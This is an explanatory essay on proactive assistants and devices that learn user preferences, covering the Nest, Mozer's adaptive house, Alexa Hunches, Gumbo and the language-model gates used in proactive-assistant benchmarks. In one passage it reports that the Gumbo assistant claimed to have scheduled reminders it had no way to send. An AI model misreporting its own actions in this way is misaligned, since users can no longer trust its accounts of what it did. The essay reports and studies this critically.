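OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are meant to find ways to help without being asked, so users need to express limits as well as requests. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules as the way users set preferences for what a dot does. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time.

 

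Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, by Amanda Caswell, came out two days after OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. It distinguishes between letting an assistant find a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign up with a new provider. A user might write this as the rule "look for cheaper internet, but don't sign me up for anything". That covers Caswell's case, but it is less clear whether the dot may give a provider the user's address to get a quote, or accept a discount from the current provider that restarts a 12-month contract. The user might be furious about either, even though both save money.

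### "Don't bother me at dinner unless it's important"

This instruction is about holding back, which people tend to leave out of their rules. Anyone at the table would understand it, but a device must infer a good deal that the instruction leaves unstated.

| Words | What the device has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Don't" | Whether the rule is for tonight or every night |
| "bother" | Whether a silent message on a phone lying face up counts |
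| "me" | Whether it may tell someone else at the table instead |
| "at dinner" | Whether dinner is a time on the clock, the event of sitting down or the state of eating, and whether a sandwich at a desk qualifies |
| "unless" | Whether it must pass on important news or merely may |
| "important" | Whether this means serious or unable to wait, and for whom |
| Nothing | How sure it has to be, and what to do afterwards with the messages it held back |

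Phone settings handle most preferences about interruptions crudely. A user who wants only important calls during dinner can silence notifications from seven to eight and let calls from a few chosen people through. These rules are easy to predict, but they fail when dinner is late or when a stranger calls from the hospital with important news.

"Important" is the hardest word in the sentence to interpret, because important news isn't always urgent. A job offer can usually wait until after dinner, while a delivery driver at the wrong door can't wait, even though the matter is trivial. The user probably means something like "unless I'd lose a lot by hearing it after dinner", which the expected-utility rule can handle. If hearing urgent news at once is worth 49 times as much as an undisturbed dinner, the device should interrupt whenever the chance that the news is urgent is above 1 / (49 + 1),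 or 2%. If it is worth only three times as much, the threshold is 25%.

The word "urgent" needs different thresholds for different messages. Suppose that one in ten evening calls from a child's school is urgent, and that missing an urgent call is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. The device should then put every call through, and nine times out of ten the user will leave the table for something minor, such as a lost sweater. The user would probably conclude that the device was ignoring the rule, even though it was applying the user's own values correctly.

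The device could ask about all this when the user gives the instruction, but most users won't want to answer seven questions about dinner. It would do better to ask only about the one or two choices that would change its behavior most. It could also show which of last week's calls and messages it would have let through, since people may find it easier to judge a real call from the school than to define "important".

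Even then, the user will end up correcting the device. If it puts through a call from the user's brother and the user says "that wasn't important", the complaint could be about the brother, the subject of the call or its timing.

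## Preferences learned from behaviour

Many devices learn mostly from what people do for their own reasons, rather than from deliberate feedback such as a complaint that a call "wasn't important", so that nobody has to write rules or answer questions. They infer that a person who did something before will want it again. If the owner turned the heating down at ten on Monday and Tuesday, the thermostat turns it down at ten on Wednesday.

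Inferring a future preference from behaviour depends on three premises: the device sensed the behaviour correctly, the behaviour expressed a preference, and the preference will recur. The conclusion can be weak even when each premise is fairly likely. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

People don't always want a device to do for them what they usually do themselves. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a computer user who kept switching between a cricket match and a dashboard of charts. A model predicted much of this correctly, including the return to the match in full screen. But the user might be horrified if the computer opened the match unprompted, particularly if they were sharing their screen in a meeting.

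### One lowered thermostat, three reasons

In an invented example, a woman who lives alone turns her thermostat down from 70°F to 64°F at ten on Monday night. The thermostat compares three possible reasons for the change.

| Reason | Initial probability | What she wants from now on | Chance she does it again on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sleeps better in a cool room | 40% | 64°F every night | 90% |
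| Her dinner guests had made the room hot | 40% | No change | 10% |
| She has just opened a large heating bill | 20% | Less heating, mostly while she is out | 50% |

If she turns the heating down again on Tuesday, the probability that she likes a cool bedroom rises to 72%, the probability that she did it because of the guests falls to 8%, and the probability that she did it because of the bill stays at 20%. Repetition helps rule out one-off causes such as the guests, but here it can't rule out the bill, which is a lasting reason and calls for a different schedule. Knowing whether she also turns the heating down when she leaves for work would help more.

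If a thermostat starts lowering the temperature for a user who used to do it herself, it can no longer even record whether she would repeat the choice. She may leave the setting alone because she likes it, because she is already asleep, or because she assumes she set it herself.

### A house that programmed itself

Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tried this kind of learning on a whole house in the 1990s. In *The Neural Network House*, he argued that home automation had never caught on because its benefits seldom outweighed its drawbacks. One drawback was the programming, since most people didn't even want to program a video recorder. His house was supposed to program itself by observing its residents.

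The lights in Mozer's adaptive house had to come on before anyone entered a room, because the system was too slow to wait for a motion sensor. According to his slides, *The adaptive house*, a neural network (a program that learns from examples to make predictions) received 107 inputs every quarter of a second, describing recent motion, doors, sound, which zones were occupied and the time of day. For each of eight zones, the network estimated the chance that someone would enter in the next two seconds. Mozer then retrained the network on its misses and false alarms.

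The house could check these predictions within seconds, without anyone's help. But they were only about where people would be, and the house also had to learn how much light and heat people wanted there.

For heating, Mozer put energy and discomfort in the same currency, dollars. Mozer (1996), in *The Neurothermostat*, describes a controller that searched for the sequence of heating decisions with the lowest expected total cost over a fixed period ahead. It carried out the first decision and then searched again, so it could change its plan if someone came home early. Simplified, the quantity it minimised was:

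Expected cost = cost of energy + (chance that someone is home × cost of their discomfort), summed over the period

Suppose it costs 50 cents to warm the house by six o'clock, and coming home to a cold house is as bad as losing $2. The controller should heat the house if there is more than a 25% chance that someone will be home at six.

In simulations with artificial and real records of when people were home, the controller had lower costs than three conventional policies. This held however Mozer weighted comfort against energy, and whether or not the occupants' routines were regular. These results are good evidence that predicting occupancy helps. But the simulations calculated discomfort with a formula, so they can't show whether the formula matched how anyone felt.

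The people in the house could supply that information by correcting the house's choices. Mozer treated each manual adjustment as a sign that the house had failed to meet someone's needs, and used it as a training signal. People make these adjustments anyway, but they tolerate a lot of discomfort before getting up to change a setting. If someone puts up with a dim hallway because the switch is at the far end, a house that is also designed to save energy will keep the hallway dim.

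### What the Nest misread

The Nest thermostat brought this kind of learning to ordinary homes in 2011. It cost $249, while programmable thermostats cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to build a schedule from people's adjustments and then kept revising it. Another feature, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving temperature after the thermostat had detected no movement for about two hours.

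Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought a Nest thermostat. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when they came and went, what they changed and how they felt about the results. Most participants liked the Nest overall, mainly because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. Its learning was less popular. Nine said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines. Another eight said the learning did not work well.

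Their complaints include examples of all three premises failing. The sensing premise failed for a man who was working at home when Auto-Away treated the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day while he was out, and he regretted turning Auto-Away off.

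Another man's adjustments were a poor guide to the temperature he wanted. In his first week with the Nest, he was "adjusting it all the time, because it was fun to do", and the thermostat turned these adjustments into a schedule he called crazy.

A third man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The Nest detected the change correctly, but he wanted it only for her visit, and the Nest added it to the schedule. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. He had been happy with the Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

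Other owners thought the Nest learned too little from them. One called it "arrogant" because it changed the temperature back after she set it to 75°F for the evening. A single learning speed can't suit both her and the man with the visiting daughter, because a thermostat can't distinguish between adjustments that differ only in their reasons.

Some owners worked around these problems by deleting the small changes from the schedule. The man who had played with his Nest erased everything and started again, making no more than three adjustments a day so that it would learn only what he intended. Later he deleted some temporary changes that it had remembered, and it stopped learning, which he thought was "probably my fault". Another man entered his schedule by hand to keep the Nest from learning his family's habits. These owners were adjusting their own behaviour to suit a thermostat that was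 meant to learn from it, though surprisingly few wanted to give up its learning features.

The participants were also unusually patient. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men, and most of the group were affluent and keen on technology. Ordinary buyers would probably have done less checking and deleting.

Yang and Newman made three proposals. In the first, *exception flagging*, the thermostat learns from adjustments as usual, but people can mark one as an exception for it to ignore. The father could have marked the change he made for his daughter. This is simple to build and takes no effort on ordinary days. But people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, and Yang and Newman weren't sure when to ask them afterwards.

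The second is *incidental intelligibility*, explaining the device in small pieces while people are using it for something else. When someone lowers the temperature, for example, the display might show a note that the thermostat will do the same tomorrow. This is more realistic than a page of explanations, because few people want to study a thermostat. Such a note would also have prompted the father to object before the change reached the schedule.

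Their third proposal, *constrained engagement*, is that the device should get occasional, thoughtful input from its owner without requiring much attention. The owner can supply information that sensors can't detect, such as how many guests are coming to dinner. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly succeeded at this, because people enjoyed using it and looking at its record of their energy use.

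That success didn't last. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi revisited nine of the households when they had owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Many people couldn't remember when they had last looked at their schedule. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households found that the Nest was not doing what they thought. One man's Away setting cooled his empty house to 80°F, although his normal daytime setting for an empty house was 85°F, so he had wasted energy every time he told the thermostat he was leaving. A couple who believed that their Nests knew what they liked discovered that one of the thermostats had no schedule.

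Another owner admitted that he had faith in his Nest because "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it". He didn't correct the thermostat for about a year, but this is little evidence that he approved of what it did, because he had no idea what it was doing.

### Suggesting a change instead of making it

A device can also show people what it has inferred and let them decide. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a summer 2014 test of this idea. The system, ThermoCoach, used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to work out when a home was usually empty. It then emailed the household its current schedule and three alternatives, with predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a warning about how much each would reduce comfort. People could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

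All 36 households in the interviews had a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, a second used its automatic features, and a third programmed it by hand and received ThermoCoach's suggestions. The third group used 4.7% less energy than the manual group and 12.4% less than the automatic group. Eight of its 13 households adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 households had been keeping the same temperature all day. Of these, the six that received suggestions all began using an energy-saving temperature for part of the day, and none of the other nine did.

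This is fairly strong evidence that concrete suggestions can change what people do. It is weaker evidence that a device should suggest changes rather than make them, because the two systems also learned different things. ThermoCoach learned when people were out and was designed to save energy, while the Nest learned from adjustments that people often made for comfort. An automatic system with ThermoCoach's sensors might have saved as much energy, but it might also have put pets at risk of overheating. One participant kept rabbits at 79°F during the day, and ThermoCoach suggested 87°F because it treated a home without people as empty.

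The current Nest's option to suggest schedule changes helps in cases like the father's adjustment for his visiting daughter, because he could reject the suggestion. But the option doesn't help the thermostat infer why he made the adjustment.

In 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches, a feature of its voice assistant Alexa. If a user said good night while a light that was usually off at that hour was still on, Alexa could mention the light and offer to turn it off. In 2021 Amazon let users choose to have Alexa act on some hunches without asking.

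When Alexa asks whether to turn off the porch light, it gets an answer about that light on that night. Once it acts without asking, its main evidence is whether anyone complains, and a person in bed won't see that the light has gone off. If the light was on for a teenager coming home late, a question would have prevented the mistake. Without one, the parent may hear about it at breakfast and never tell Alexa, which then gets no evidence that it made a mistake. But someone who has answered "yes" to the same question for 60 nights is understandably tired of it.

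Alexa+, Amazon's successor to Alexa, acts unprompted in more ways. When Amazon announced it in February 2025, the company said the assistant could tell people to leave early because of heavy traffic, or point out that something they wanted to buy was on sale. The traffic warning is like a hunch, since the user's routine gives the assistant a good idea of what they want. The sale alert is harder to judge by behavior. A purchase may show that the user welcomed the alert, or only that a shop's advertising worked. Amazon earns money either way, so it has less reason than the user to find out which it was.

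### What a device never finds out

*Censored feedback* means that a device sees the results only of the choices it makes. Suppose a device opens the bedroom blinds only if it estimates at least a 50% chance that its owner wants them open. Based on other customers, it estimates 30% for seven in the morning, so it leaves them closed. This owner would like them open at that time on 70% of mornings. But because the device never opens them at seven, the owner never thanks it or tells it off for doing so, and its estimate stays at 30%.

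If the device had made the opposite mistake, estimating 70% when the owner wants the blinds open on only 30% of mornings, it would have opened them, annoyed the owner and soon corrected its estimate. Errors that make a device act therefore tend to get corrected sooner than errors that keep it from acting, which can last for years.

The problem is less serious when people can do the job themselves. If the owner keeps opening the blinds by hand at seven, the device can learn from that, as LookOut learned when its user opened the calendar without its help. The problem is more serious when people wouldn't think to ask for the help, because nothing they do will show that they would have liked it.

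Auto-Away had a version of this problem. Residents could correct it when it mistook an occupied house for an empty one, but nobody was home to notice the opposite mistake. One of Yang and Newman's participants suspected that his family had corrected it so often that it had almost stopped turning on. Months later he blamed the thermostat's position on the wall, so his first explanation may be wrong. But four of the ten diary households wasted energy because Auto-Away failed to turn on when they were out.

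A device can avoid getting stuck by sometimes acting when its estimate is below the threshold. Suppose that opening the blinds does 0.6 units of good when the owner wants them open and 0.6 units of harm when the owner doesn't. Each trial loses 0.24 units on average if the 30% estimate is right, and gains 0.24 if the true figure is 70%. With a 10% chance that the true figure is 70%, ten trial mornings lose about 1.9 units in total on average. If ten trials are enough to show which figure is right, the device recovers the loss, on average, after about 80 more mornings.

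That trade-off is reasonable for something as minor as blinds, but it would be a bad one if the owner were a nurse who had just come off a night shift. The device could instead ask her at noon whether she would have liked the blinds open at seven. This would disturb her less, but she may not remember, and people sometimes guess wrongly about what they would have wanted.

People often dismiss or ignore what a device offers. Suppose an assistant estimates a 50% chance that its user wants reminders about bills. A user who wants them still dismisses 40% because of bad timing, and a user who doesn't want them dismisses 90%. After one dismissal, the chance that the user wants the reminders falls to 31%, so the assistant should become more cautious but not stop sending them. If the reminder arrived during a meeting, when the dismissal rates might be 85% and 95%, the chance falls only to 47%.

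Ignored offers are even harder to interpret. Five of the 13 ThermoCoach households adopted none of its schedules. When Yang and colleagues asked why people had rejected or edited the suggestions, some said the temperatures were too extreme, and others wanted a cool bedroom. One woman was too busy, and another participant didn't remember receiving the email. A program that recorded only whether people clicked the button could not have distinguished a forgotten email from a deliberate refusal.

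Accepting a schedule can also be a misleading sign of what a user wants. One participant thought the schedule she had activated was working well, but she kept turning the thermostat down from 83°F. She didn't realise until the final interview that the schedule was setting it that high. Another household clicked on a schedule and didn't notice that it had failed to activate.

### Learning from everything on the screen

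A thermostat detects only a few kinds of behavior, so more evidence might help it distinguish between possible reasons for what someone does. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that can learn from almost anything people do on a computer. Its *general user model* is a collection of plain-English statements about a person, each with a confidence score. If someone opens a wedding invitation, the software may record with high confidence that they are invited, and with low confidence that they need to rent a suit.

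The software turns screenshots, notifications or emails into text and filters out what it predicts the user wouldn't want it to keep. A language model then proposes statements about the user, looks for related earlier ones, and revises them all using the new evidence. Each statement has a decay score, so "is debugging a memory leak" fades faster than "is a PhD student". A thermostat could use a similar score for "has guests".

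The researchers tested the model on 18 people's last 200 emails. Participants judged about 76% of its statements to be correct, including all of those with the highest confidence score. One mistake came from a phishing email, whose contents the model treated as the participant's own interests. The model had correctly detected that the email arrived, but receiving an email doesn't express a preference.

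The researchers describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, but their figures support this less than the researchers suggest. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The model scored 0.17, where lower is better. Giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the model's individual confidence scores were only slightly better.

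They also built an assistant, Gumbo, that used the model to make unprompted suggestions. Five people ran it for five days, and on the first day it only observed. The model's statements were about 79% accurate, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every statement. The researchers attribute this to underconfidence. That is safer than overconfidence, but a device that acts only when these scores pass a threshold will miss many occasions when it should act.

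Gumbo used Horvitz's expected-utility rule to decide whether to show a suggestion. Its language model estimated the probability, the benefit and the harm from mistakes using information about the user, so nobody had to enter these values. The rule treats each suggestion separately, so too many still got through, and the researchers added a limit of one per minute.

Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One person received a moving plan that took account of her roommate, her budget and the date, although half of the conversation it drew on was not in English. Another got an outline for a research paper in his usual format. Neither had thought of asking, so censored feedback would normally hide both cases. Gumbo also inferred that one participant was planning his honeymoon and would rather do it himself, because he enjoyed planning trips, so it offered a few ideas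 and left the planning to him.

Many of the other suggestions were poor. Gumbo offered help with things people were finishing or had already done, and another 21% of its suggestions were on the right track but failed when it tried to carry them out. It told one man it had scheduled reminders so that he could watch basketball at work, but it had no way to send them. Current models would make fewer mistakes of that kind. The five participants were friends of the researchers or friends of friends, and one said he would never have installed Gumbo otherwise, so their enthusiasm may not be typical.

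When a user gave a suggestion a thumbs-down, Gumbo recorded it as another observation, "User disliked the following suggestion", and left the model to interpret it. This is more sensible than a fixed penalty, because the model could take into account that the user was in a meeting at the time. But Shaikh and colleagues didn't test whether the model interpreted this feedback correctly.

### Practising on simulated people

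A new assistant has no record of its owner's behavior, and its early mistakes may lead the owner to turn it off before it can collect one. Google Clips started with choices made by other people instead. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used fictional personas.

Researchers took 1,000 fictional profiles based on US census statistics and had a language model, GPT-4.1, write a week of activities for each. At various moments an assistant proposed something, and GPT-4.1, playing the person, said whether the proposal was welcome and why. This produced about 100,000 examples, which they sorted by five kinds of preference: timing, priorities, how much the assistant may do alone, style, and how its behavior should vary with the situation. They then trained a small model on these examples. Running on a phone, it could adapt to an individual user by storing small adjustments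 to its internal calculations and updating them after each piece of feedback.

In further simulations, the untrained model agreed with the simulated users about whether to step in at a given moment only 14% of the time, while the trained model agreed 82% of the time. The improvement is large, but the untrained model's score is oddly low. If all of its answers were usable, it would have scored 86% by doing the opposite of whatever it decided. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning a better default rather than better judgment about when to step in.

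The results also depended heavily on which language model played the users.

| Model playing the users | Agreement on timing | Rated quality of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 had also produced the training examples, so the assistant had probably learned how GPT-4.1 represents people. With Llama, agreement on timing fell by more than half, but the simulated users rated the assistant slightly higher. Xuan and colleagues sensibly treat these scores as comparisons between methods, not as estimates of how real people would react.

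The assistant improved as the number of simulated people rose from 10 to 100, but not from 100 to 1,000, possibly because the extra profiles repeated the same preferences. The simulated people's weeks also included too much work, at 24% of activities, compared with 6.5% for similar people in a national survey. Their stated preferences, such as disliking interruptions while chopping onions, don't come from experience of being interrupted.

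The researchers also showed 34 real people pairs of responses to everyday situations. The participants preferred the assistant's personalised response 62% of the time, but the assistant had personalised those responses for fictional people, not for them. The result suggests that the assistant had learned something about what people generally like, but not that it could learn what a particular person likes.

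A second experiment with the same participants came closer to testing that. Some used an assistant that adapted to their feedback over ten illustrated situations, some used one that didn't adapt, and some used one that alternated between the two. Those with the adaptive assistant gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. Each group had about 11 people, so the differences could be due to chance. The participants also weren't actually cooking, driving or sleeping when the assistant spoke.

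The adaptive assistant counted an ignored suggestion as evidence against what it had done. Xuan and colleagues call this a practical approximation, since silence could also mean that the person was distracted, with someone, or still unsure what they wanted.

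## Language models that decide when to speak

Gumbo used a language model to estimate how useful a suggestion would be, then applied Horvitz's rule to decide whether to show it. A language model can also make that decision directly, acting as the assistant's *gate*, the part that decides whether to speak or act.

Language models normally answer whatever they receive, but a model that decides when to speak should usually stay silent. Designers therefore divide what the assistant observes into chunks, such as a few seconds of video, the speech before a pause or one event on a computer. After each chunk, the model receives a record of what has happened so far and either intervenes or stays silent.

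In EgoProactive, a 2026 contest for wearable assistants, the model received video in chunks of about eight seconds, filmed from the viewpoint of someone doing a practical task, along with that person's opening request for help. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes the entry that won the division for larger models.

Umapathi first trained a model to write out its whole response, which was either an interruption or a marker for silence. It interrupted at only 146 of the 1,058 moments that called for it, though all 146 were correct. Learning what to say is much harder than learning whether to speak, and the model had to learn both from the same examples. Umapathi then had it answer with one word, "yes" or "no". A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the software can compare these two and ignore the rest:

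Chance of speaking = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 30% and "no" has 20%, the result is 60%. The assistant speaks if the result is above its threshold, which designers can change without retraining the model.

The model also needs a record of its own recent decisions. Without one, it had no information about whether it had already helped, and it interrupted after every chunk.

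The contest scored only the decision to speak, so Umapathi's program filled in the words from a template. Its score doesn't show that anyone would have found the interruptions useful. Some programmers ignored well-timed but empty messages, which suggests that deciding when to speak is hard to separate from deciding what to say.

### Why accuracy misleads

As with the email assistant, accuracy flatters a model that never speaks: if 10 of 100 chunks call for help, it scores 90%.

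*F1* combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro-F1*, the contest's official score, is the average of the F1 for speaking and the F1 for silence. The silent model has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100% for silence, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 for speaking is zero, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. Because a model that never speaks can still score this high, Umapathi chose between models using the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two F1 scores, which is zero if either score is zero.

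| | Always silent | Selective | Always speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted interventions made | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 6 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The silent model and the selective model have the same accuracy, although only the selective one ever helps. Interrupting was the correct choice in 54% of the chunks in the contest's released videos, so a model that never interrupted scored 0.31 on macro-F1 and one that always interrupted scored 0.35. Umapathi's first trained model scored 0.45, and the yes-or-no version scored 0.70.

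The geometric mean is useful for detecting a model that has stopped making decisions, but it doesn't measure user preferences. The selective model in the table helps six times and interrupts needlessly six times. A user who dislikes a needless interruption more than they value the help would be better off with the silent model, even though it scores zero.

### The first benchmarks

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, which tests whether a model can propose useful tasks based on what someone does on a computer. Its test set has 233 events from coding, writing and daily life. After each event, the model either proposes a task or stays silent. For training, the researchers used GPT-4o to help simulate another 6,790 events.

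To judge proposals automatically, the researchers had three people vote on whether to accept each proposal in a separate set of examples, then trained a model to imitate the majority. The model agreed with people on about 92% of test cases. GPT-4o was a much worse judge because it approved every offer of help that people had marked as unneeded. In a more recent test, Oh, Do and colleagues (*Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 2026) found that language models acting as judges often confuse an assistant's competence with its trustworthiness.

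In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on ProactiveBench with the same judge.

| Model | Results from | F1 | Proposals the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on the benchmark's data | 2024 | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 74% | 34% |

The newer models are clearly better, but a third of the best model's proposals were still unwelcome. These F1 scores aren't comparable with the contest's, partly because Lu and colleagues counted correct silence towards recall.

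*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies when an assistant should help someone who is away from their desk. Its benchmark contains 1,000 situations, each describing what a person wearing smart glasses and earphones might see and hear, what notifications arrive and what sort of person they are. The model rates the need for help from 1 to 5, and the assistant acts at 3 or above. The best of the small models the researchers trained made the right decision 89.4% of the time.

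*Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on this benchmark with worked examples but no special training. GPT-5.5 scored 90.8%, only slightly better than the 2025 model. The two models made opposite mistakes, though, and a wearer who hates interruptions would notice the difference. The 2025 model raised false alarms in 9.1% of cases and missed 1.3%. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms in 2.0%, which leaves about 7.2% as misses.

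GPT-5.5 was less restrained on ProactiveMobile, a benchmark of phone use. Ding and colleagues found that it made a recommendation in 24% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### One model or two

It makes sense for the same model to decide whether to speak and to write the message, because the value of speaking depends on what the assistant has to say. But this means running a large model thousands of times a day, and most of the time the assistant will stay silent. A small gating model can instead run continuously and call the larger one only when needed. Some smart glasses already divide their hardware this way. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a low-power chip monitors motion and wake words while the main processor sleeps.

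Ding and colleagues put a gate with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in front of a model with 9 billion. The pair made unwanted recommendations in 7.2% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 13.5% for a single model of the larger size trained on the same benchmark. About half of the improvement came from training the larger model better, since it reached 10.4% without the gate. The pair also wrongly stayed silent in 35% of the cases where it had to interpret screenshots.

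Liu and colleagues built an even smaller gate, with 1.16 million trainable parameters plus a standard text encoder. It represents a user's activity as a network of events linked to files, applications and web pages. It estimates in one pass whether to act and which of these items matter. It takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 for the fastest language-model gate they tested.

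Adding this gate raised the ProactiveBench F1 of all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Better timing explains little of this gain. When the researchers kept everything else and let the language model respond to every event, the average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the gate's list of relevant items with random ones lowered the average F1 by 8.6 points. The experiment is good evidence that a small gate takes little compute, and that telling a model which file the user cares about improves its suggestions.

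Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, get some of the savings with a single model. Their assistant follows a conversation and, at some pauses, offers its wearer a hint of one to three words, such as a name they are trying to remember. The model has 16 layers, which process the text in turn. A small classifier checks the output of layer 6 in one version and layer 10 in another. If the classifier decides on silence, the model stops there. Otherwise the remaining layers run and the model writes the hint.

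With the exit at layer 6, each silent pause uses 6/16, or 37.5%, of a full pass through the model. If the assistant speaks at 13% of pauses, the average before it writes any words is

0.375 + 0.13 × 0.625 ≈ 0.46 of a full pass

A separate gate of the same size needs a full pass every time, and the hint-writing model adds 0.13 of a pass, for a total of 1.13. In practice, the single model took a little over half as long as the pair, because writing the hints takes time too.

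The researchers tested it on 28,058 pauses in 866 dialogues, of which 12% called for a hint.

| | Exit at layer 6 | Exit at layer 10 | Separate gate and writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the decision to speak | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Needed hints delivered with exactly the reference wording | 29% | 29% | 26% |
| Hours to process the test | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.32 |

Repeated training runs suggest that the layer-10 version only matches the separate gate, while the layer-6 version may be slightly worse. Requiring exact wording makes the test harsh, since a good synonym counts as a failure.

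The separate gate spoke at only 3.5% of the pauses where it should have stayed silent, but there were so many such pauses that 24% of its hints were false alarms. If only 3% of pauses needed a hint and the gate made errors at the same rates, more than half of its hints would be false alarms.

Talukder and Haque didn't test the model on a consumer device. On a four-core cloud processor, a compressed layer-6 version took about 1.8 seconds to decide and another 7.8 to write a hint, by which time most conversations would have moved on. They used written transcripts, so they didn't test how the model handles misheard speech. People rated only hints given at pauses already labeled as right, so the ratings don't measure the model's timing. Most of the 1,144 ratings came from one person. In those ratings, the single model scored level with the pair in the table but below a pair with a larger writer,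 although it had beaten both on exact wording.

Replacing a gate can also change the effect of a user's settings. Across six gates, Talukder and Haque found that the threshold needed to keep false alarms to 2% of silent pauses ranged from 0.21 to 0.73. An update could therefore make an assistant speak much more often, even if the user had carefully adjusted the slider and left it unchanged.

### Where the labels come from

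A gate learns from examples labelled "speak" or "stay silent", and few recordings come with such labels. Umapathi tried two ways of making more.

In the cheaper method, a language model read a written narration of each video and marked the chunks in which an assistant should speak. This cost about half a cent per clip and produced labels for 59,359 chunks from 953 clips. In the other method, a language model queried a vision model about parts of the video and had to confirm each detail before using it in a label. It also had to give reasons for staying silent. This cost about five cents per clip and produced 13,730 labels from 234 clips.

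A model trained only on the narration labels scored 0.49 on the contest's held-out videos, while one trained on HoloAssist, an unrelated set of real recordings, scored 0.59. Umapathi attributes the lower score to narration that described things the model couldn't detect in the video. For example, if a narrator writes that someone has picked up the wrong screw, that moment is labeled as a time to speak. But the model receives fewer than one frame per second, and the screws may look identical in those frames, so it can only learn to guess from that example.

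Training on the video-based labels as well as the contest's own labels raised the model's score on HoloAssist by 0.021 but lowered it by 0.042 on videos like the contest's. Umapathi took the drop as a sign that the model had stopped overfitting to the released videos. The explanation is convincing, and the entry won with a macro-F1 of 0.718 on hidden videos, though the runner-up scored 0.713. But Umapathi gives no score for a model trained on the video-based labels alone, so the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of label directly.

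The labels also depended heavily on the instructions to the labelling program, which marked 11% of chunks for interruption under one version and 53% under another. The second figure nearly matched the contest's 54%, though Umapathi had revised the instructions after studying where earlier labels differed from the contest's. The two percentages reflect different ideas of how much a coach should talk rather than facts about the videos.

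The division into chunks also affects the score. An interruption that the labelling program placed a second late could fall into the next chunk and count as both a miss and a false alarm. Allowing a second's leeway raised the program's score by about 0.05.

### Who decides that a moment is right

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human judgment than most studies. Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models in simulated situations, such as preparing for a trip, on whether they came too early or too late, or did too much or too little. Each response was judged by only one of them.

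| Source | What makes it right to speak | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The user would accept the proposed task | Annotators, then a model trained on their votes |
| Yang and colleagues | The need for help is at least 3 out of 5 | Annotators for 200 situations; language models for the rest, with human checks |
| Umapathi | The reference labels put an interruption in that chunk | The contest's labels, supplemented by a labelling program |
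| Talukder and Haque | A hint would help at that pause | A language model reading the dialogue |
| Pei and colleagues | The help is useful, well timed and within the user's wishes | One annotator per response |

Unlike the user studies of programmers and writers, none of these tests had the people receiving help say whether they wanted it at the time. Yang and colleagues came closest, because their annotators based the first 200 situations on their own daily lives.

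Talukder and Haque also tried labels based on what people said in recorded meetings. They marked a pause as needing a hint if the speaker's next words included a name or other detail that the speaker had mentioned in earlier meetings but not in the last few moments. These labels don't rely on a language model's judgment, but they mark moments when people remembered the detail by themselves, so a hint would have told them what they were about to say. The trained gate did hardly better on these labels than a simple formula based on 11 features such as turn-taking.

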